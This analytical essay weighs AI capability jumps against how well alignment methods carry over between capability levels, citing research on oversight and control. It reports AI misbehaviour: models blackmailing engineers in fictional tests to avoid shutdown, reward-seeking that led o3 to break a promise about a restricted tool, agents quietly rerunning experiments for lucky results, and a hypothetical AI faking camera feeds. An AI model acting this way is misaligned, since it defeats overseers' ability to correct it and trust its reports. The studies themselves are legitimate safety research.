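Ord thinks the loop of AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. Today's loop runs through thousands of researchers and AI systems, and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first. In the older picture, which Ord associates with Yudkowsky, a single program rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can intervene. Coding may not be what holds research back. Research also requires choosing experiments, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and in July Ord didn't think AI had demonstrated these abilities.

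Recent tests mostly support Ord on this point. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new way to improve a model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and the technique that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better results by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models probably remembered the human method from their training data but still failed to match it, so they evidently had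 trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. In August, Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a research contest between models. The models differed greatly in skill, but none produced a fundamentally new method. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI for its staff to use. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

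Ord's explanation for this pattern is that models have improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, because they can try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that worked. Most other skills can't be checked this way. To learn to run a café by this method, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord also suspects that progress might level off because of growing complexity or some fundamental limit, even after AI had mastered every research skill. And a new superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate who learns quickly but has never managed a company through a recession. Ord guesses that such experience could take from six months to twenty years to acquire, depending on the job.

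People who expect an explosion can accept nearly all of these test results. Epoch measured whether a model could invent something good on its own, but in a company, people can supply the occasional new idea while models do almost everything else. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction, and that at Anthropic, by the company's own account, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If AI progress consists mainly of many small improvements, that division of labour may be enough for an explosion. Ord also sees the kind of ideas progress requires as the crux. Rare ideas such as neural networks would be a serious bottleneck if progress depended on them, and current models haven't shown that they can produce such ideas.

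The acceleration also surprised people who were well placed to predict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had expected little acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed with the company that the models posed little catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reports that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the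 company's own thresholds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a chance of about 31% that DeepMind will report a crossing by the end of 2027.

Neither side has shown whether r is above 1, but a capability jump doesn't require an explosion. Ord worries that even a temporary acceleration could fit five years of progress into one, and that society would miss the small accidents that normally lead people to regulate a technology. A planner who shares Ord's doubts about an explosion can still prepare for a jump of that size.

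### Evidence on continuity

Google DeepMind chose its target level on the assumption that capability won't leap ahead of its inputs, which Shah and colleagues defend partly from the history of technology. They argue that when thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into parts, and a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks or is one contribution among many. Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several inventions that put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its trend, but such cases were hard to find.

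AI models have also improved fairly smoothly, at least on broad measures. One study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another, which extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, missed by as much as 20 points, so a fairly smooth trend still leaves room for sizeable surprises. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown without an obvious break. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds of skilled human work in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their title that such abilities "are getting harder to measure", which will make a break harder to spot if one comes.

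Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step of scaling. They found only a few, and the two they describe came with roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more. Some apparent jumps come from how the task is scored. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model earns credit only for getting them all right. If its accuracy on each step improves from 50% to 90% and then to 98%, its score jumps from 3% to 59% and then to 90%, even though the underlying skill improved gradually. Shah and colleagues admit that this is only partly reassuring, because the final score is often what matters. For example, a hacker who completes only four of the five steps in an attack doesn't get in.

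They can therefore tolerate some jumps, as long as these are not too large, frequent or general. They think a sudden gain in one narrow skill is less dangerous, because the system's other weaknesses will probably keep it from carrying out a complex plan.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, is a good test of that view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Companies that used Mythos reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but they also spent far more on the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software tool, tried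 the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Seven months is a real jump in one skill, and Epoch AI thought that making the model widely available would force people to patch software much faster. But the jump is still far short of the nine-month case. Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump to people who see only a few points along the way. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step at Mythos, whereas the internal models suggest a sustained acceleration.

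All of this evidence for continuity concerns inputs, so it doesn't rule out very fast progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues respond that AI would then have to speed up safety work too, so that the thought put into preparation kept pace, which is a demanding condition. If AI made capability research five times faster but alignment research only twice as fast, each calendar year would bring five years' worth of capability progress and only two years' worth of preparation. Ord considers this kind of imbalance one of the main dangers, since AI may help more with programming than with alignment or governance.

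Developers can make the jumps between tests smaller by testing more often, but testing on a regular schedule may not be enough. Epoch AI found that a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skills, while the version released in April was much stronger. A company that tested the earlier version and then waited for the finished model would have missed most of the improvement as it happened.

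## Whether methods carry over between easier and harder cases

If capability can rise sharply between two tests, a safety method may have to work on a system very different from the one its designers tested it on. *Transfer* is how much of a method's effect at one capability level remains at another. People who aim at superintelligence rely on downward transfer, because they expect that a method that can align a superintelligence will also align weaker systems. People who work on the next few models rely on upward transfer, unless they plan to redo the work at every level.

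### The case for solving the hardest version first

The best argument for aiming at the hardest plausible level has four premises:

1. A method that works in the worst case also works in milder cases.
2. Researchers can find such a method.
3. They can have it ready before anyone needs it.
4. It will be cheap enough that developers actually use it.

If all four are true, a planner hardly needs to forecast capability, which is a considerable advantage when the future is deeply uncertain. The reasoning in OpenAI's Superalignment footnote depended on at least the first.

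The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris supports the first premise with a comparison to cryptography in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. A cipher that is secure under that assumption is also secure when eavesdropping is rare, so they didn't have to estimate how common it is. If no cipher had met this standard, they would have learned that people must protect the line itself. Alignment researchers sometimes reason the same way. They may assume that they'll have no tools for looking inside the model, even though they don't believe this, so that their training scheme would still work if it were true.

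The comparison works because a permanent eavesdropper can do everything an occasional one can. Assumptions about tools are similar, since a scheme that needs no tools still works when somebody supplies them. A superintelligence can likewise do any harmful thing that a weaker system can, so a barrier that holds a superintelligence should also hold the weaker system. But capability is a bit different because many alignment methods also need the system to do something useful, such as understand an instruction or explain a plan, and a weaker system may do this badly. The first premise is therefore safe for barriers but doubtful for methods that rely on the system's own abilities.

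### Three reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse different reasons for worst-case thinking, and admits to confusing two of them until a few days before writing the post. Three of the reasons are relevant to the first premise, and the requirements a method must meet differ greatly depending on which one applies.

One reason methods may not carry over to harder cases is that an opponent is searching for flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to slip a harmful plan past a team of reviewers, and the reviewers learn to block 990 of them. If an AI chose among the 1,000 at random, the danger would fall by 99%. But an unaligned AI searching for a way through will find one of the other ten, so the danger hardly falls. Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that people in this situation should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

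Another possibility is that most of the models training could produce are bad. Training adjusts a model until its outputs score well, and many different models would score well. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued that there are more ways for training to end in a deceptive model than in a robustly aligned one. If so, a developer will probably get a bad model because bad ones are more common, not because training favors them. Suppose 60 of every 100 models that training might produce are misaligned, and a test catches nine-tenths of those while passing all the good ones. Six bad models and 40 good ones get through, so even this imperfect test cuts the chance of ending up with a bad model from 60% to 13%.

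The cryptographers' third reason was that they wanted a general solution. Somebody who assumes the worst for this reason can drop an assumption that makes the problem impossible, because they aren't making a prediction. The method can't rely on conditions that might not hold, but it doesn't have to be perfect. For example, a training scheme that halves the rate of deception without any interpretability tools is general in this sense.

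Methods need to be nearly infallible only against a model that searches for their flaws, and a model too weak to plan around its reviewers can't do that well. Partial methods are worth having for such models, even though they would fail against a superintelligence.

The distinction between a searching opponent and an unlucky draw isn't always clear, though. If a developer keeps retraining until a model passes the test, retraining starts to select for models that beat the test, even though nothing in it intends to deceive anyone. The 13% above is then no longer reliable.

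Shlegeris also mentions failures that are individually unlikely but numerous, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If there are a hundred independent failures with a 0.5% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. This is a reason to take many separate precautions, which a single perfect training method wouldn't replace.

### Looking for a method on paper

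In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how he looks for an alignment method that works even in the worst case. The aim is to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano proposes a training algorithm and then tries to tell a plausible, though not necessarily likely, story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If the story still makes sense after he fills in the details, the algorithm has failed, and he repairs or replaces it. An algorithm also fails if it would leave its users unable to compete with developers who ignore safety.

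Christiano describes an AI that uses human feedback to choose plans. It predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans with high ratings. In his failure scenario, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show something pleasant but false. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but nothing we know rules it out.

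Giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed may not solve the problem, because the AI may have found its model of the world through an enormous search that nobody can divide into pieces small enough for the assistants to check. The model predicts things that cameras can't record, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who use it are still exposed to the same fraud, but they fall behind their competitors if they refuse.

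Another repair is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano first objected with a story about an AI that simulates everything atom by atom. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that includes itself. A milder version, in which the AI reasons in concepts simpler than ours but alien to us, held up, and Christiano went back to looking for a repair.

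Looking for plausible stories of how an algorithm could fail can be much faster than running experiments, because it is often easier to think of one such story than to find out how a trained network behaves. It also doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will look like. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, and expected that a failed search would at least identify some hard cases.

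Christiano admitted that the guess came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The standard is also vague. When another researcher asked how compelling a failure story has to be, Christiano answered that a story counts as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, so two careful people could disagree about whether an algorithm has passed. Passing would mean that there were some convincing arguments for the algorithm's safety and that nobody had found a failure in a few years, which falls short of proof.

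Christiano had also called egregious misalignment a somewhat strange failure that developers should be able to avoid. One reader responded that most physically possible bridges would collapse at once, yet real bridges rarely do. Another replied that this argument depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands up. I think this is the real difficulty with the second premise, because nobody had a comparable sketch of a solution for the worst case in 2021 or has one now.

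### What the Alignment Research Center has produced

By 2026 ARC had formulated part of this search as a mathematical problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher, sets out the plan. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a million, a developer who tests it on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC wants to estimate the rate of such behaviour from the model's weights, without waiting for an example, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

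An estimator of ARC's kind never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose someone wants to know whether more of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They check 1,000 and find 520 with an even number and 480 with an odd number. Ordinary sampling would project that 4% lead onto the whole billion. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect a tie and adds only the surplus of 40 found in the check, so it estimates a lead of 40 in a billion.

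ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for every type of network there is an estimator of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has such an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It starts with statistics of the inputs, works out the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

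This is a real result, but it is far from a method for aligning anything. It concerns an average over random networks, whereas training gives a network structure, and any deception would be part of that structure. ARC hopes to detect the structure and use it to correct the estimates, but doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher writes that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs and, recently, very little on defining the behaviour it would train for. Work on a further idea, detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly paused, and nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

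ARC has also had to narrow the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. This is sensible, but it would limit the method to models whose training the developer can observe.

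The third premise, that the method will be ready in time, looks weaker still. Christiano expected that even after a theoretical success, the practical work would be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. Christiano also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and so wanted people to do experiments in parallel. The ARC researcher expects that techniques for choosing what to align a model to won't be testable for years. That may be too late if expert-level AI arrives before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider quite possible. AI could speed up the mathematics, especially since the search for estimators divides into separate problems. But a system that proves theorems can help only once somebody has stated the theorem, and nobody has done that for some of ARC's ideas.

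Christiano noted that it matters a lot whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as an unaligned one. ARC hopes the extra cost will be manageable, but nobody can measure it until a method exists.

If we grant the first premise, use Christiano's 25–50% for the second, and give the other two even odds each, the chance of getting a usable method this way is 6 to 13%. The even odds are invented, and research with a low chance of success can still deserve funding. But the claim that the hard case covers the easy one sounds close to a truism, and it would be easy to accept it and forget how much the conclusion depends on the other premises.

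### Whether supervision carries upward

The opposite hope is that work on present systems will carry over to stronger ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team looked for a way to test this before superhuman models existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers.

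The measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the copy trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 75%, that model has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | an added training term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
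| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% across small gaps | training through a chain of intermediate models helped, especially for larger models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | the chain of intermediate models did not help |

The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which was encouraging because they could simply have copied their supervisors' mistakes. But the worst results came on the preference task, the one closest to how companies align chatbots. The added term in the first row rewards a model for trusting its own answer when it disagrees with its supervisor. For the smaller student models, it did slightly worse than plain training, so this fix for the harder case did not carry over to the easier one.

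When the large models were much more capable than their supervisors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered roughly another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training too much on weak labels.

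Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment may have been easier than the real problem. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, so it could learn to predict what a human rater would say instead of what is true. Their large models were less likely to be good at imitating small ones. Second, their large models were trained on plenty of human-level writing, so the right answers were in some sense already in their training data, but no equivalent superhuman writing exists.

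In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) later studied how often a weaker overseer can catch a stronger system that is trying to get past it. They had language models of different strengths play four such games and measured the gap between players on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If five checks each work 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

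With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight's estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game, and it fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from simplified games and from trends that Engels and colleagues fitted to the models of the time, so they are not forecasts for a real company. Even so, oversight that works about half the time on one task may fail about nine times in ten on another with the same gap in general ability.

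### Training that generalised and training that did not

Methods can also fail to transfer between situations even when capability stays the same. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, but in the tests the models used tools and acted on their own.

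Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented cases that closely resembled three tests of misbehaviour, and in which the AI always behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens (word fragments) of such material it fell to about 1%. They then tried a quite different approach, training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this material lowered the rate as much as the 85 million had.

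The advice training also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit, where training on near-copies of the tests had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released Anthropic model that had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have badly underestimated how often it misbehaved.

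In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similar benefits survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can determine what a model learns from later alignment training, so two models given the same alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents.

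This is good evidence that some alignment training generalizes well beyond its examples, but much weaker evidence that the methods transfer to higher capability levels. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models. They saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 on, but write that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and tested whether the methods transferred to larger models. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But that is less than one order of magnitude in size, while the models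 in the 2023 experiment spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Size and compute are different measures, so the comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems such as supervising a system that people can't easily check, which is the difficulty in the harder cases.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* from December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training generalised well and very similar-looking training didn't. Lindsey also reports that the team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work, towards research that should help with safety immediately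 or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. In 2023 interpretability was Anthropic's best hope for the harder scenarios, and much of it now serves existing models.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A method can appear to transfer because the model has learned what scores well with its evaluators. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards proper work, a model that aims to do the task properly will behave identically to one that aims for a high score, so the researchers had to separate the two motives.

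The researchers made two copies of the model and trained them on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and a developer that prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If, hypothetically, the first copy then used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 40 percentage points, meaning that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the developer's. To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

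In o3, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the model's preference between other authorities changed comparatively little. The honesty of the version from late in training also depended on what it believed the grader wanted. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Beliefs about the grader affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

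This result came from a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so we can't infer from it how strongly a finished product seeks reward. The trend followed the amount of reinforcement learning, which isn't the same as capability. The result still weakens the case for upward transfer, because companies are doing more reinforcement learning on each generation. If it holds for later models, good scores on alignment tests will become less informative as those models improve. Højmark and colleagues add that a developer who trains against the bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

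All of these experiments share a limit that better design can't entirely remove. Researchers can't responsibly put a powerful AI in a situation where it could actually succeed if it went rogue, which Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a "dangerous input." They can stage a fictional version, as Anthropic did with its blackmail tests, but then they have to assume that the model would act the same way if the opportunity were real. This assumption matters less for today's models, which Kutasov and colleagues judge aren't yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. It would matter far more for a superintelligence, whose failures could be catastrophic.

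Failures in today's experiments are easier to interpret than successes, though they aren't conclusive either. If oversight already fails across a modest capability gap, anyone who expects it to work across a much larger one needs to explain what will change. Sometimes they can. On the language benchmarks of 2023, larger models recovered more of the performance gap because they already understood the tasks better. A success across a modest capability gap doesn't show that the method would work on a system that can recognise the test, or on one whose answers nobody can check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if alignment transfers poorly to more capable systems.

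## What it costs to be wrong in each direction

Methods often fail to carry over between capability levels, so a research programme that aims at the wrong level can't count on adapting its results later. It may overprepare by planning for a jump to superintelligence when progress turns out to be gradual, or underprepare by planning for the next few models when a jump is coming.

This invented example compares the two mistakes using three research programmes with equal budgets. The near-term programme works only on aligning the next few model generations, the hard-target programme works only on aligning superintelligence that arrives after a jump in capability, and the split programme divides its budget equally between the two. The table shows the percent chance of avoiding catastrophe under each programme.

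| Programme | Gradual world | Jump world |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 95 | 20 |
| Hard-target | 85 | 45 |
| Split | 92 | 37 |

In a gradual world, choosing the hard-target programme over the near-term one gives up 10 percentage points. In a jump world, choosing the near-term programme over the hard-target one gives up 25. Decision theorists call this kind of gap regret. These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily make overpreparing the worse mistake. But the table is realistic in showing that overpreparing also makes catastrophe more likely, rather than only wasting money, because a gradual world still contains dangerous models that the hard-target programme neglected.

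### Preparing for a jump that does not come

The most direct drawback of overpreparing is that it takes effort away from work on harms that do occur. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list many such harms, including discrimination, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They think AI safety research concentrates too much on what models could do and too little on what people do with them. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

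AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argues that the imbalance runs the other way. At major AI conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the forecasters estimate that all companies combined employ about 125 alignment researchers, a rough figure extrapolated from a 2022 estimate. Still, work on superintelligence has probably displaced very little in AI research as a whole. Displacement is more likely inside an alignment team, where the same few people could work either on how a superintelligence might hide its goals or on coding agents that delete their users' files.

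Overpreparing also commits researchers to methods that they can't test on any existing system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on signs that doctors were already treating sepsis. Hospitals could discover this because they could compare the predictions with real patients. An equally basic mistake in a method for superintelligence could go unnoticed for ten years. If capability rises gradually, researchers will later have much better systems to experiment on, and they may have to redo a lot of the early work.

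Precautions can also delay products and make them more expensive to run. Suppose a company treats every new model as a possible superintelligence. It keeps the model on isolated computers, has a second system check each action, and releases it six months late at twice the price. If the model was never that dangerous, patients whose doctors would have used it to catch a missed diagnosis were harmed with no gain in safety.

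How much harm a delay does depends on how quickly people adopt AI, and each side's view of adoption is in slight tension with its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They point out that factories needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads that slowly, delaying a model's release by six months does little harm. AI Futures Project expects much faster adoption and cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. On that view, a delay would deprive a great many people of the model's benefits at once. In either case, research on precautions doesn't delay any product until developers apply them.

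People who warn about transformative AI too early can also lose credibility. Ord observes that when forecasters name a year, most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate one important possibility, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, and Ord expected some people to dismiss its authors during 2027. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, Ord thinks the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by the time their advice is needed.

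According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the scenario forecasters' dates for AI that beats top human experts drifted later during 2025. By November 2026 they had moved earlier again, to between September 2027 and September 2028. The forecasters may therefore escape the embarrassment that Ord predicted, but they are once again associated with a date close enough for everyone to check.

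An accurate warning can still damage the credibility of whoever gives it. Way Into AI reports that Christiano now thinks the chance that AI takes over in the next twelve months is nearer 10% than 1%. If the risk is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that the year will pass without a takeover, and many people who heard the warning will then remember it as a false alarm. Three such warnings in a row, all correct and independent of one another, would pass without a takeover 73% of the time.

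### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In 1976 the United States vaccinated 43 million people against a swine flu pandemic that didn't come. That February, doctors had isolated influenza viruses from patients at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and provisionally identified them as swine flu. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne heard about them on the day *The New York Times* printed his warning that a pandemic might be imminent. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne recalls developing a fast-growing strain for a vaccine, which doctors tested on 3,000 people. The vaccine given to the 43 million used a variant of that strain.

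The virus never turned up outside Fort Dix. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* recounts that federal authorities suspended vaccination after ten weeks because early surveillance data suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome was about seven times as frequent among vaccinated people. The syndrome is a rare nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts the extra risk from the vaccine at about one case per 100,000 people, or roughly 430 cases among the 43 million vaccinated. That is a serious harm, but a small one compared with a severe pandemic.

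The damage to trust was harder to repair. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review that the new health secretary Joseph Califano commissioned, describes how the health authorities progressively lost credibility. The programme also interfered with ordinary medicine. Within two weeks of taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release stocks of influenza vaccine that officials had withheld after the link to Guillain-Barré emerged. Some of that vaccine also protected elderly and ill people against A/Victoria, an ordinary strain that was circulating at the time, so a precaution against swine flu, which never spread, was delaying their protection.

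A bad result doesn't prove the decision was bad. Kilbourne maintained that the case for vaccination rested on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation. But part of the reasoning looks weak now. Sencer and Millar, two insiders, note in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that Kilbourne had described flu pandemics as arriving every 11 years. By 2005 the world had gone 37 years without one, and newspapers were calling the next one due.

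The more useful criticism is that the government committed itself to vaccinating people when it could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Kilbourne opposed stockpiling at the time, with some reason, since flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate. But nearly all the harm came from the injections rather than from developing the vaccine. Alignment research on superintelligence is like developing the vaccine, because a planner can fund it without restricting every AI company before there is any sign of a jump in capabilities.

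### Whether policies for superintelligence backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about such restrictions. They regard AI as "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but slowly, and that people and institutions will stay in control of it. On this view, most of the danger comes from people who use AI for their own ends.

To contain a superintelligence, governments would want very few organisations to have powerful AI, so they might require licences, ban the publication of model weights or restrict chip sales. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, and argue that if AI is a normal technology, it makes the real problems worse. Fewer companies compete, so power and profit become more concentrated. Thousands of applications end up relying on the same model, so one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through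 the near-universal Windows systems of the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies get the deep access that safety research needs. Relying on scarcity also leaves everyone unprepared if someone steals the weights.

Policies that help if AI is a normal technology can also do harm if it becomes superintelligent. Openly available models, for example, would help many people defend themselves against ordinary misuse but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between the two views. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, should help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Some, such as promoting open models, would help only if it is, and they would pursue these cautiously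 and stay ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to do so.

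AI Futures Project replies that the distinction doesn't hold. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and ordinary forecasters disagree widely about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. AI Futures Project also says the argument implies a paradoxical rule that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as though they were sure of their safety. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. One camp extrapolated its growth. The other, which turned out to be badly wrong, relied on the decent rule of thumb that very bad scenarios are usually unlikely, even if it couldn't say exactly why this one was.

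On nonproliferation, AI Futures Project says that almost nobody wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before open models do. Limits on those companies, or treaties between countries, could then reduce both the risk of misalignment and the concentration of power.

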